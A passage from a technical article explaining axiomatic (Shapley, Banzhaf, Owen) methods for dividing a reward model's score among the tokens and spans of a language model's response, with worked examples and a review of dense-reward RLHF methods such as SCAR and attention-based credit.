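# Axiomatic approaches to dividing a preference score among the tokens and spans of a model's output

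## One score, many tokens: the problem and the axioms

Credit assignment means working out which parts of a long sequence of decisions produced its result. In a large language model, the decisions are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model emits one after another. The result is often a single number for the complete response, called its sequence score. This score may come from a human judge or from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. A span is any contiguous piece of the response treated as one unit, from a single token up to a sentence or a reasoning step. A span's credit is the share of the sequence score that a method assigns to it.

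Engineers want credits so that training can strengthen the choices that led to the score instead of everything in the text. Auditors want them to find out whether a high score came from, for example, the correct answer or the flattering first line. A single score can cover a lot of text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives lengths from about 500 tokens for a school-level mathematics problem to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem.

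Much of the vocabulary for dividing a score among tokens comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley listed a few properties, or axioms, that a reasonable division of a group's joint earnings ought to have, and proved that exactly one division has them all. Some methods for token credit use Shapley's division directly. Others depart from it in ways that the axioms make easy to state.

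### What comparisons of whole responses leave open

A reward model usually learns from pairs. Raters see a prompt x and two complete responses and choose one, and developers fit a scoring function r so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, write out the standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers the chosen response y₁ to the rejected response y₂:

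P(y₁ preferred) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))), so only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 8 and 6 give y₁ a 0.88 probability of being preferred, and so do scores of 108 and 106. The comparisons therefore determine a response's score only up to an additive constant, which can differ for each prompt.

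Token credits within a response are far less constrained. Suppose the sequence score is the sum of the token credits. The formula uses only that sum, so a five-token response with a score of 8 could have credits of (8, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0, 8) or (100, −92, 0, 0, 0), and all three would fit the raters' choices equally well.

Many responses share their opening tokens, but this overlap does not determine each token's credit if that credit may depend on the text before the token. Let h be any function of partial responses that equals zero for the empty response and for every complete one. Add to each token's credit the value of h just after the token minus its value just before. These additions sum to zero over a whole response, so every total is unchanged and the new credits explain the data exactly as well as the old ones, no matter how many complete responses are compared.

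A developer can settle how to split the score by assumption, for instance by requiring that a word get the same credit wherever it occurs. But then a caveat would get the same credit on its own as beside the answer it qualifies, which is clearly wrong. The developer can also pay people to mark the good and bad tokens, but Koo and colleagues describe such annotation as expensive and prone to disagreement. A third option is to adopt an axiom, which rules out splits by a general principle and needs no further labels.

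### Spans as players

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a worth to every subset, or coalition, with the empty coalition worth zero. For text, the players are the spans, and v(S) is the score of the response when only the spans in S are present and the others are masked, deleted or resampled. If the empty response has a nonzero score, we subtract that score from every coalition's score. As *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out, this leaves the differences between coalitions unchanged. It also removes the unknown constant for each prompt.

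Here is a small case to carry through the rest. A response has three sentences. Sentence A states the correct answer, sentence B states the same answer again in other words, and sentence C is a caveat that helps only beside an answer. The scores are:

- v(A) = v(B) = 6, and v(AB) = 6, because the repetition adds nothing
- v(C) = 0
- v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 8

Most rules for dividing the 8 points among the three sentences start from the marginal contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the score changes when span i joins the coalition S. Averaging the scores of all the coalitions that contain a span doesn't isolate what that span adds, because a coalition's score includes the contributions of all its spans. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) show this with a three-player game in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. Player 1 adds exactly 1 to any coalition,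 but the averaging rule gives that player 4.25. If player 2's contribution then rises by 3 points, player 1's figure rises to 5.75, even though player 1 still adds only 1.

A marginal contribution depends on who is already there. Sentence A adds 6 to an empty response, 8 to a lone caveat, and nothing at all once B is present. The Shapley value averages over this by letting the spans arrive in every possible order:

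| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |

The general formula collects the orders in which the same spans come before i:

Shapley credit of i = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all S that do not contain i

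The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, the formula gives ⅓ × 6 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅙ × 8 + ⅓ × 0 = 3.33, as in the table. Each added span doubles the number of coalitions, from 8 with three spans to over a million with twenty, so computing exact Shapley values by brute force is impractical for the separate tokens of a long response.

### The four axioms and Shapley's proof

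Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the sequence score minus the score of the empty response. Symmetry requires two spans with the same effect in every coalition to get equal credit. A and B are such a pair, since swapping one for the other never changes a score. The null player axiom gives zero credit to a span that doesn't change the score of any coalition. Linearity requires credits to combine in the same way as scores. For example, if a developer scores responses as 0.7 times helpfulness plus 0.3 times safety, each span's credit for the combined score must be 0.7 times its helpfulness credit plus 0.3 times its safety credit.

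Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, gives it as symmetry, linearity and a "carrier" axiom, under which any group containing all the players who matter divides the whole worth among its members. The carrier axiom implies both efficiency and the null player axiom.

The uniqueness proof is short and shows what each axiom contributes. It relies on unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a set R, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of R and 0 otherwise. For text, this is like a one-point bonus that a response earns only when it contains all the spans in R.

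The axioms allow only one way to divide that point. Spans outside R never change the score, so the null player axiom gives them zero. Efficiency then requires the credits of R's members to sum to 1. Any two members of R are interchangeable, because a coalition that lacks either of them scores 0, so symmetry makes their credits equal. Each member of R therefore gets 1/|R|.

Linearity extends this result to every other game. A game assigns a value to each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, and there are equally many unanimity games. These unanimity games are linearly independent. If a weighted sum of them were zero everywhere but some weights were not, its value at a smallest coalition with non-zero weight would equal that weight, a contradiction. So every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and a linear rule's credits for the unanimity games determine its credits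 for every game. The Shapley formula satisfies all four axioms, so it is the only rule that does.

The weights in the sum are called dividends. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) describes a dividend as the value a coalition creates beyond what its subcoalitions can obtain. In the three-sentence example, the dividends are 6 for A, 6 for B, 0 for C, −6 for A and B together, 2 for A with C, 2 for B with C, and −2 for all three. The −6 corrects for counting the same answer twice, and the −2 for counting the caveat's bonus twice. Dividing each dividend equally among the sentences in its coalition gives A a credit of 6 − 3 + 1 − 0.67 = 3.33 and C a credit of 1 + 1 − 0.67 = 1.33.

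The dividends of two or more spans are interactions, parts of the score that belong to no span alone. The Shapley value splits them evenly and then adds everything up, so a reader who sees only 3.33, 3.33 and 1.33 has no way to tell that A and B are redundant. (Interaction indices, which a later section takes up, report such terms separately.)

The theorem also proves less than people sometimes assume, because it picks one division for a given v, and somebody still has to choose v. Gevaert and Saeys treat how to remove parts of an input and how to average as separate choices, and they cite earlier work in which methods that share a supposedly unique set of axioms contradict one another in practice. The example shows how easily this happens. If the reward model gives a stray caveat −1 instead of 0, the Shapley credits become 3.5, 3.5 and 1, although no response containing an answer has changed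 its score. Raters compare complete responses and seldom see a caveat with nothing to qualify, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score such a fragment, and the credits depend on that guess.

### What appears when an axiom goes

The following credits all divide the same 8 points, or try to.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 8 | none |
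| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | efficiency |
| Banzhaf | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | efficiency |
| Prefix difference | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | symmetry |
| Uniform | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 | null player |

Leave-one-out credit is the drop in score when one span disappears from the full response. Removing A leaves B and C, which still score 8, so A gets 8 − 8 = 0. B gets 0 for the same reason, and C gets 8 − 6 = 2. The Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power, averages a span's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other spans with equal weight. A adds 6, 0, 8 and 0 to the four coalitions it can join, an average of 3.5, and C adds 0, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) contrasts this equal weighting of coalitions with the Shapley value, which gives each coalition size the same total weight.

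Both rules are semivalues, the family of rules that satisfy monotonicity (no span gets negative credit if adding spans never lowers the score) and all the earlier axioms except efficiency. According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), each semivalue corresponds to a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. A span's credit is its expected contribution when a number p is drawn from that distribution and each other span is included independently with probability p. In the example, for a fixed p, A's expected contribution is (1 − p)(6 + 2p) and C's is 2(1 − (1 − p)²). Fixing p at one half gives the Banzhaf credits, fixing it at 1 gives leave-one-out, and drawing it uniformly from the interval gives Shapley. For a fixed p, the three credits sum to 12 − 4p − 6p², which is 12 when every span is judged alone (p = 0) and 2 when every span is judged against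 the full response (p = 1).

*Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, and calls the Banzhaf index unsuitable for dividing a payoff. But the Banzhaf value has an advantage for text. If two players merge into one, the merged player gets exactly the sum of what the two had before. If A and B are treated as a single span, its Banzhaf credit is 7, the sum of their separate credits of 3.5 each. The span's Shapley credit is also 7, but A and B had only 6.67 between them, and C drops from 1.33 to 1. Shapley credit therefore depends on how the text is divided, which is awkward when a tokenizer splits words for reasons unrelated to credit.

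Efficiency seems unnecessary when only the ranking of players matters. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* reports the common view that it is then a redundant normalization step, and cites experiments in which semivalues that violate efficiency often did better than Shapley on downstream tasks. But when the goal is to divide the score itself, ignoring efficiency and rescaling the credits afterwards breaks linearity, because the factor needed to make them sum to 8 differs from game to game. Rescaling can also produce a nonsensical division. Multiplying the leave-one-out credits by 4, for example, gives 0, 0 and 8, which assigns the whole score to a caveat that is worthless alone.

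The order of text complicates the symmetry axiom. Prefix difference credits a span with the change in score when the response grows to include it: 6 − 0 for A, 6 − 6 for B, 8 − 6 for C. It uses only the first row of the table of arrivals. A theorem of Robert Weber's covers the general case. In the form used by Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, the methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and monotonicity are exactly the random-order values. These average a span's marginal contributions under any chosen probability distribution over the orders of arrival. The Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally probable, and prefix difference is the case where the text's own order has probability 1.

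Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) show in *Shapley-like values without symmetry* that every efficient, additive rule that keeps each player's credit between its smallest and largest marginal contributions is a mixture of fixed-order rules. Many mixtures lie between the extremes. For example, requiring only that A arrive before B leaves three of the six orders, and weighting these equally gives credits of 6.67, 0 and 1.33.

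Breaking symmetry may not be a defect. Lee and colleagues think symmetry itself has a weakness, which they call the copier attack, where a player who duplicates another's contribution takes half the credit for it. Sentence B does this to sentence A. Its redundant restatement earns 3.33 points under the Shapley value and none under prefix difference. However, prefix difference depends on the scores of unfinished responses, and a reward model trained on finished ones may score those badly.

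The table doesn't reveal the problem with the uniform split, which gives each sentence 8/3, because all three sentences change the score in some coalition. If we add a fourth sentence D that never changes any score, the uniform credits fall to 2 each, and D gets as much credit as the answer. The Shapley value gives D zero and leaves the other three credits unchanged.

Rules that fail only linearity are less familiar. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) describes one that divides the total equally among the players who make a difference to at least one coalition. In the example it gives 2.67 to each of A, B and C and nothing to D, so it passes the other three tests. It fails linearity if, say, one criterion awards 1 point for A and a second awards 3 points for B. Dividing the two scores separately gives 1 to A and 3 to B, but dividing their sum gives 2 to each. If a developer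 combined several reward models, the credits would therefore depend on whether the scores were combined before or after they were divided.

### How a score reaches the tokens in training

In reinforcement learning, the policy chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. The token-level decision process treats each token as a separate action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the episode ends when the response ends.

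Koo and colleagues describe how common software assigns rewards to tokens. The last token receives the entire sequence score plus a KL penalty, and every earlier token receives only the penalty. The penalty is −β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. (The average of that logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ.) The constant β sets how strongly training resists drift away from the reference.

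A policy-gradient method samples responses and raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to some number. That number is usually based on the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end, because a token cannot influence earlier rewards. Subtracting the reward-to-go expected before the token was chosen gives an estimate of the advantage. A positive advantage means the token did better than the policy's average choice in the same state.

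Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the expected part with a second network, the value function, which predicts the eventual return from each partial response. PPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. Instead, it samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so every token of the best response has an advantage of 1.41, including those in the repetition and the caveat. Zhang calls this "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

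Credits affect training when a developer gives them as rewards along the way instead of giving the whole score at the end. Each token still receives a reward-to-go, which can differ greatly from the token's own credit. If we ignore the KL penalty and put the whole score on the last token, the reward-to-go at the start of A, B and C is 8, 8 and 8. If we instead give each sentence's credit at its end, it is 8, 2 and 2 with prefix differences, 8, 4.67 and 1.33 with Shapley credits, and 2, 2 and 2 with leave-one-out credits. A's leave-one-out credit is zero, but its reward-to-go is 2 because of the credit for the caveat two sentences later. Any efficient rule gives a reward-to-go of 8 at the start of the response. A separate section covers policy invariance, the question of whether such changes alter which policy is best.

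### Credit as a signal and credit as an explanation

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, distinguished two reasons for valuing a player's position. One is to distribute what the players earned together, for which he considered efficiency a natural requirement. The other is to help a single player judge their prospects, and he saw no reason why such judgments should sum to any particular total. Training and auditing do not match these two cases perfectly, but the parallel is close enough to be useful.

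When credits train a model, the policy's total reward for a response is the sum of that response's credits. The reward model scores the full response ABC at 8 and sentence A alone at 6, but their leave-one-out credits sum to 2 and 6. A policy choosing between these two by the sum of the credits would pick A alone, despite its lower score. If it could choose any combination of the three sentences, it would pick A and C, whose credits of 8 and 2 sum to 10. That response does have the top score of 8, so in this example the credits rank some responses wrongly but still lead the policy to a response with the top score. The wrong ranking comes from the lack of efficiency alone, since leave-one-out satisfies the other three axioms.

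Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that efficiency does not guarantee good incentives either. They consider a creator who can choose between several ways of producing a piece of work and who cares only about her own credit. No rule that satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity can guarantee that the most valuable choice also earns her the most credit. In their example, one version is worth a tiny amount and is entirely her work, while the other is worth 1 and rests entirely on somebody else's contribution, so she prefers the first. They have human authors in mind, and a policy is in a better position because it writes every token and collects every token's reward. The problem would arise in a scheme that updated each token using only its own credit.

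An auditor changes nothing about the response and can ask narrower questions, such as how much the score would fall if a given sentence were deleted. The answers here are 0, 0 and 2. They are valid, but the zeros don't show that the correct answer has no effect on the reward model's score. Zhang makes a related point about reference actions. A token's credit depends on the kind of replacement it is compared with, so readers can't tell which comparison produced a number labelled only "credit".

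In practice, people also use explanation scores as training rewards. Koo and colleagues turned token scores from two explanation tools into rewards for PPO. The tools were SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from masked copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input. The researchers passed the scores through a softmax, which makes every share positive and the shares sum to one, then multiplied the shares by the sequence score. Applied to the Shapley credits of the four sentences above, this conversion cuts the caveat's credit from 1.33 to 0.50 and gives the irrelevant sentence D a reward of 0.13. The rewards still add up to the sequence score, but the conversion violates the null player axiom and linearity.

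Their results with SHAP alone were mixed. Compared with ordinary training, which puts the score on the last token, SHAP lowered the average test reward from 5.94 to 5.91 on a dataset of helpfulness preferences but raised the win rate against the starting model from 48.7% to 54.0%. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, the reward rose from 4.35 to 4.46 and the win rate fell from 57.6% to 53.8%. They had not expected much from explanation scores alone, and they got better results after searching for a way to weight several kinds of credit.

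## SCAR: Shapley values as token rewards

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards, uses the Shapley value to train language models. It divides an ordinary reward model's score for each sampled response among the response's spans, and gives the policy each span's credit as a reward when the span ends. It needs no extra human labels and no second model to critique unfinished text, but it calls the reward model many more times, mostly to score text with spans missing.

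### Cutting up a response and scoring the pieces

The choice of players depends on the length of the response. For very short responses, Cao and colleagues treat every token as a player. For medium ones, they use a constituency parser, which arranges the words of a sentence in a tree of nested grammatical phrases, and treat phrases from that tree as players. For long responses, each sentence is a player. Larger spans require less computation, but all the tokens in a span then share one credit.

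The value of a coalition is the reward model's score for the response with the missing spans replaced by empty spaces and the remaining tokens kept in order. In the three-sentence example, v(AC) would be the score of the answer, a gap, and then the caveat. Cao and colleagues describe a better definition that they did not use. It would keep the spans in S, have the policy rewrite the missing parts, and take the expected score. The reward model would then score only complete text, but the policy would have to generate new text for every coalition, so they use blanks as a substitute that takes less computation.

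The paper's example is a short movie review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The review scores 10.0, and ordinary training would put all 10 points at the end. SCAR gives 4.0 to "moving" and 2.2 to "powerful". It gives negative credit, as low as −1.8, to the tokens of "disturbing to sit through", and none to the end-of-text token.

### Grouping spans to reduce the cost

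Exact Shapley values require a score for every coalition, so SCAR computes Owen values instead. Guillermo Owen introduced these in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. They count only the orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

If A and B form a group in the three-sentence example, four of the six orders remain, and the average contributions are 3.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 1 for C. If B and C form a group instead, the averages are 3, 3.5 and 1.5. A and B still have the same effect in every coalition, but B now gets more credit because it shares a group with the caveat. The Owen value is one of the random-order values described earlier, so it satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom. It guarantees symmetry only for spans with equivalent places in the grouping. Cao and colleagues cite symmetry as an advantage of Shapley values, but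 the values they compute can violate it.

Koo and colleagues also use Owen values and write that they provably equal Shapley values, but the two differ in the example. According to the documentation of SHAP, the software that Cao and colleagues use, Owen and Shapley values agree for linear models, where each span adds a fixed amount and there are no interactions to divide.

Nesting groups inside groups reduces the number of evaluations. In a tree where every group splits in two, each level has one neighboring group, which is added either before or after a given span. A balanced tree over 16 spans has four levels, so each span's credit is an average over 2⁴ = 16 situations. All the spans together require 256 situations, compared with 65,536 coalitions for exact Shapley values. In general, a balanced tree over n spans needs about n² evaluations. A lopsided tree is deeper and can need more,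 and the SHAP documentation describes quadratic growth only for balanced trees.

Even quadratic-time computation is slow when every training step requires it. In the summarization test, 1,000 training steps on one A100 GPU took 48 hours with tokens as players and 7 hours with phrases. The two versions reached comparable rewards, although Cao and colleagues show only one run of each because the token version required so much computation.

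### Turning credits into rewards

SCAR places each span's credit on the span's last token and mixes it with the ordinary reward:

reward at token t = KL penalty + α × (credit of the span that ends at t) + (1 − α) × (sequence score, if t is the last token)

The middle term is zero if no span ends at t. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting α = 1 distributes the whole score as credits. Cao and colleagues used α = 0.8 for movie reviews and instructions, and α = 1 for summaries.

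With an α of 0.8, the rewards in the three-sentence example are the same as under the uniform split. A and B each get 0.8 × 3.33 = 2.67. The caveat gets 0.8 × 1.33 for its credit and 0.2 × 8 for coming last, which also adds up to 2.67. An irrelevant sentence at the end of the response would get 1.6 for its position alone. So unless α is 1, the null player axiom holds for the credits but not for the rewards.

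Because the credits sum to the sequence score, a response's total reward is the same for every α. Cao and colleagues use this to prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, a result the next section examines. Any benefit would then have to come from faster or steadier learning.

There is a plausible reason to expect one. PPO usually estimates a token's advantage from the rewards and value predictions that follow it, giving less weight to distant ones. The summarization test used code from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), with settings that multiply the weight by 0.95 for each token of distance. A reward 50 tokens away enters directly with a weight of about 0.08. The rest of its influence has to come through the value function, which may predict badly early in training. Credits inside the response shorten the distance between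 tokens and rewards.

### Attention weights as a cheaper split

The main competing method in the SCAR tests came from *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). A reward model is usually a transformer, a network whose layers combine information from different tokens using attention weights. When the model computes a score at the end of a response, its last layer assigns a weight to each token. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the layer's parallel attention units, rescale them to sum to one over the response, and multiply each by the sequence score. The credits take almost no extra computation because the reward model has already computed the weights. However, the policy and the reward model must split text into tokens in the same way.

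Attention weights come from a softmax, so they are all positive, and every token's credit has the same sign as the sequence score. In a review that scores 10, "disturbing" cannot get negative credit, and in a response with a negative score, even the best phrase gets negative credit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but add that responses with both good and bad parts tend to score nearer zero, which reduces the harm. The credits satisfy efficiency, but a token's attention weight need not reflect how the score would change without that token. In the movie review above, Cao and colleagues found that attention gave significant credit to the final period and almost none to important earlier words.

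Attention-based credit still helped in the original experiments. On a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55, compared with 5.78 for a model trained with a single final reward, and an automatic judge preferred its responses to that model's 69% of the time. But a uniform split reached 6.44 on the same task. When Chan and colleagues forced movie reviews to be longer, training with a single final reward often became unstable, while every method that spread the reward, including the uniform split, stayed stable. Much of the gain on such tasks therefore seems to come from spreading the reward at all, and less from identifying which tokens contributed to it. A test of Shapley credits therefore needs the uniform split as a control, and Cao and colleagues included it.

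### What the tests found

The experiments compared four ways of distributing the score: all at the end, uniformly, by attention and by SCAR. Within each task, every method used PPO with the same settings and starting model. The results are averages over five random seeds.

The first task used IMDB movie reviews. GPT-2 small received the first 4 to 8 tokens of a review and wrote 16 to 24 more, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive reviews. In the second task, Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset in at most 53 tokens. The reward model also had one billion parameters and was trained on 92,000 human comparisons. It agreed with the human choice on about 74% of validation pairs. In the third task, OpenLLaMA-7B answered requests from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset in up to 256 tokens, and the reward model had three billion parameters.

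Shuyuan Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, a later report by one of the SCAR authors, gives these average rewards on the test sets:

| Task | Score at the end | Uniform | Attention | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| TL;DR | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| HH | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

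SCAR has the highest average in each row. Its lead is clearest on summarization, where the gaps are many times larger than the spread, but on IMDB it leads attention by 0.79, only half of attention's spread.

On HH, the uniform split and attention both did worse than leaving the score at the end, so spreading the score cannot by itself explain SCAR's gain. Koo and colleagues, using the same reward model on HH, found that attention did better than a final reward, 6.24 to 5.94. The final-reward baseline differs by a full point between the two papers, while SCAR's lead over it is 0.38, so details of the training setup can evidently matter more on this task than where the score goes.

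A higher reward doesn't guarantee better text either. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, two training runs with one-billion-parameter models reached higher rewards than the others, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. Some of those summaries had no spaces between words. Cao and colleagues therefore needed a second measure, so they had other language models judge 1,000 outputs per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time and to those from attention-based credit 60.3% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses to instructions over those from the same two methods 56.3% and 54.9% of the time.

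With 1,000 comparisons the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way, so all four results are better than chance. They don't track the rewards closely, however. Attention raised the summarization reward from 1.60 to 2.85, but SCAR beat the two methods by almost the same margin, which suggests the two differed little by the judge's standards.

SCAR's extra computation per step doesn't necessarily make it slower overall. On summarization, the phrase version reached higher rewards than the baselines in the same number of GPU hours, while the token version did worse than the attention-based method. This comparison uses one run per method.

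### What a softmax does to the credits

Koo and colleagues published a month before SCAR and also started from SHAP scores, but they rewarded each token with its softmax share multiplied by the sequence score. The softmax share of a token with score s is exp(s) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores.

A variant of the three-sentence example shows how this affects negative credit. Suppose a response contains an answer that adds 6 points, an irrelevant sentence that adds nothing, and a rude remark that subtracts 2, whatever else is present. The total is 4. The lower half of the table shows the same scores divided by ten, which changes only the units.

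| | Answer | Irrelevant sentence | Rude remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley credit | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| After softmax | 3.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Shapley credit, smaller units | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| After softmax, smaller units | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The rude remark and the irrelevant sentence both get positive rewards in either case. In the smaller units, the remark gets 22% of the total. Shapley credits scale with the units, as linearity requires, but the softmax changes their proportions. It gives nearly all the reward to one span when scores are large and splits it almost evenly when they are small. The softmax preserves symmetry if the original credits had it, since equal scores get equal shares.

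The outcome is worse when the sequence score is negative. Lowering every score by 5, including that of the empty response, leaves the Shapley credits at 6, 0 and −2 but makes the sequence score −1. The answer has the largest share, so it gets a reward of −0.997, while the rude remark gets −0.0003. Average scores in Koo and colleagues' tests were well above zero, so negative scores were probably uncommon. But a method shouldn't depend this much on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

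Training with these altered credits nevertheless worked reasonably well. The weights in the first SHAP and LIME runs were fixed by hand at 0.8 on the token scores. Koo and colleagues then tuned them with Bayesian optimization, a search method for settings that are expensive to try. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. They ran 25 short trials of 80 samples each, judged each by its average reward on validation prompts, and trained a new policy with the best weights. The results on HH were:

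| Credits | Test reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 53.95% |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% |
| SHAP, tuned | 5.99 | 55.75% |
| LIME, tuned | 6.26 | 57.6% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% |

SHAP with a fixed weight accounts for most of the improvement in win rate. Tuning mainly raises the reward, which is what the search aimed for. In the last row, adding attention as a third kind of credit hurt the results, even though the search could have matched the row above by giving attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues think 25 trials were too few for the larger search. If so, some of the better results may also be partly due to chance.

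### Where zero lies

SCAR avoids the softmax, but it makes its own assumption, that the reward model gives an empty response a score of 0. Cao and colleagues set the value of the empty response to 0 and say that the credits sum to the reward model's score. Both can be true without distortion only if this assumption holds.

That is unlikely for summaries. Huang and colleagues shift their reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries average zero. On that scale, giving an empty summary a 0 rates it as highly as an average reference summary.

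Suppose the raw scores in the original three-sentence example are all 4 points lower, so that the blank response scores −4 and the full one 4. Measured from the blank response, the credits are still 3.33, 3.33 and 1.33. If the developer sets the empty coalition to 0 but keeps the other scores, the sentence added first in each order loses 4 points. Each sentence is first in a third of the orders, so each loses 1.33 on average, and the credits become 2, 2 and 0, making the useful caveat look worthless. With the irrelevant sentence D added, each of the four sentences loses 1 point, which leaves D with −1.

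Subtracting the blank response's score fixes this, and additive explanation methods such as SHAP have a separate baseline term for it. The credits then sum to the difference between the two scores. However, a long response leaves more blanks than a short one, so the baseline may vary between responses. If it does, the total reward would no longer rank responses exactly as the reward model does.

### Scoring text with holes

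SCAR makes a larger assumption, that the reward model can score fragments at all. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. The training error depends only on complete responses, so two reward models can give the same score to every complete response but different scores to every fragment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a practical version of the problem, in which scores become unpredictable when a length limit cuts answers short.

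Huang and colleagues show that a score can depend strongly on the end-of-text token. Their reward model produces a number at every token, but training uses only the number at the end-of-text token. In one sample summary, most of the displayed numbers before the end lay between −7 and −1.8, and the final one was 0.65. They call the reward undefined for a summary without an end token and replace it with −1. If a Shapley calculation treats the end token as a player, blanking out that token can change the score for reasons unrelated to the writing. This may have happened in an example from Koo and colleagues, where almost all their methods gave substantial weight to the last token. They suspect the cause is the reward model's training on that token.

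Other experiments are more encouraging. *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored the first 100 tokens of responses from a Llama model and found a correlation of 0.81 with the scores of the full responses. This figure is inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found on 50 HH prompts that the correlation rises steadily as more of the response is included. But both studies scored openings, which read like normal text that stops early. SCAR's coalitions can have gaps anywhere, so one might contain a caveat without the answer that preceded it.

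Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026) make this objection to SCAR in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, saying that standard preference reward models cannot score partial completions as SCAR requires. They apply their own method to search queries, where a few phrases are a normal input. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and the amount of computation as limitations. Shuyuan Zhang's later report is less consistent. It presents SCAR as a solution to the inaccurate scores that earlier methods got from partial text, but SCAR also scores partial text, and the report later acknowledges the same limitation.

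The test results suggest that the fragment scores contain some useful information. On summaries, SCAR's reward was 2.67 points higher than the uniform split's, which would be hard to explain if the credits were noise. Movie reviews are an easier case, because a sentiment classifier can reasonably score "moving" on its own. A more direct check would be to compare, on a few responses, the values obtained by leaving blanks with those obtained by rewriting the missing spans, the method Cao and colleagues consider ideal.

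Developers can also train reward models to handle partial text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* gives each opening the label of the full response, so the beginning of a losing response counts as losing even if the mistake comes later. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains for consistency between partial and complete scores and uses a second reward model to keep the results close to human preferences. Both methods train on openings, so a developer using SCAR would need to add examples with gaps.

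Such training doesn't help when the reward is a rule that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a case that Cao and colleagues single out. A coalition is worth 1 if it contains the line with the correct answer and 0 otherwise. This is the unanimity game for that one line, so the Shapley value gives the line a reward of 1 and the reasoning 0. The policy may have needed every step to find the answer, but blanking out a step afterwards doesn't change the written answer.

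## When a split of the score changes what the model learns

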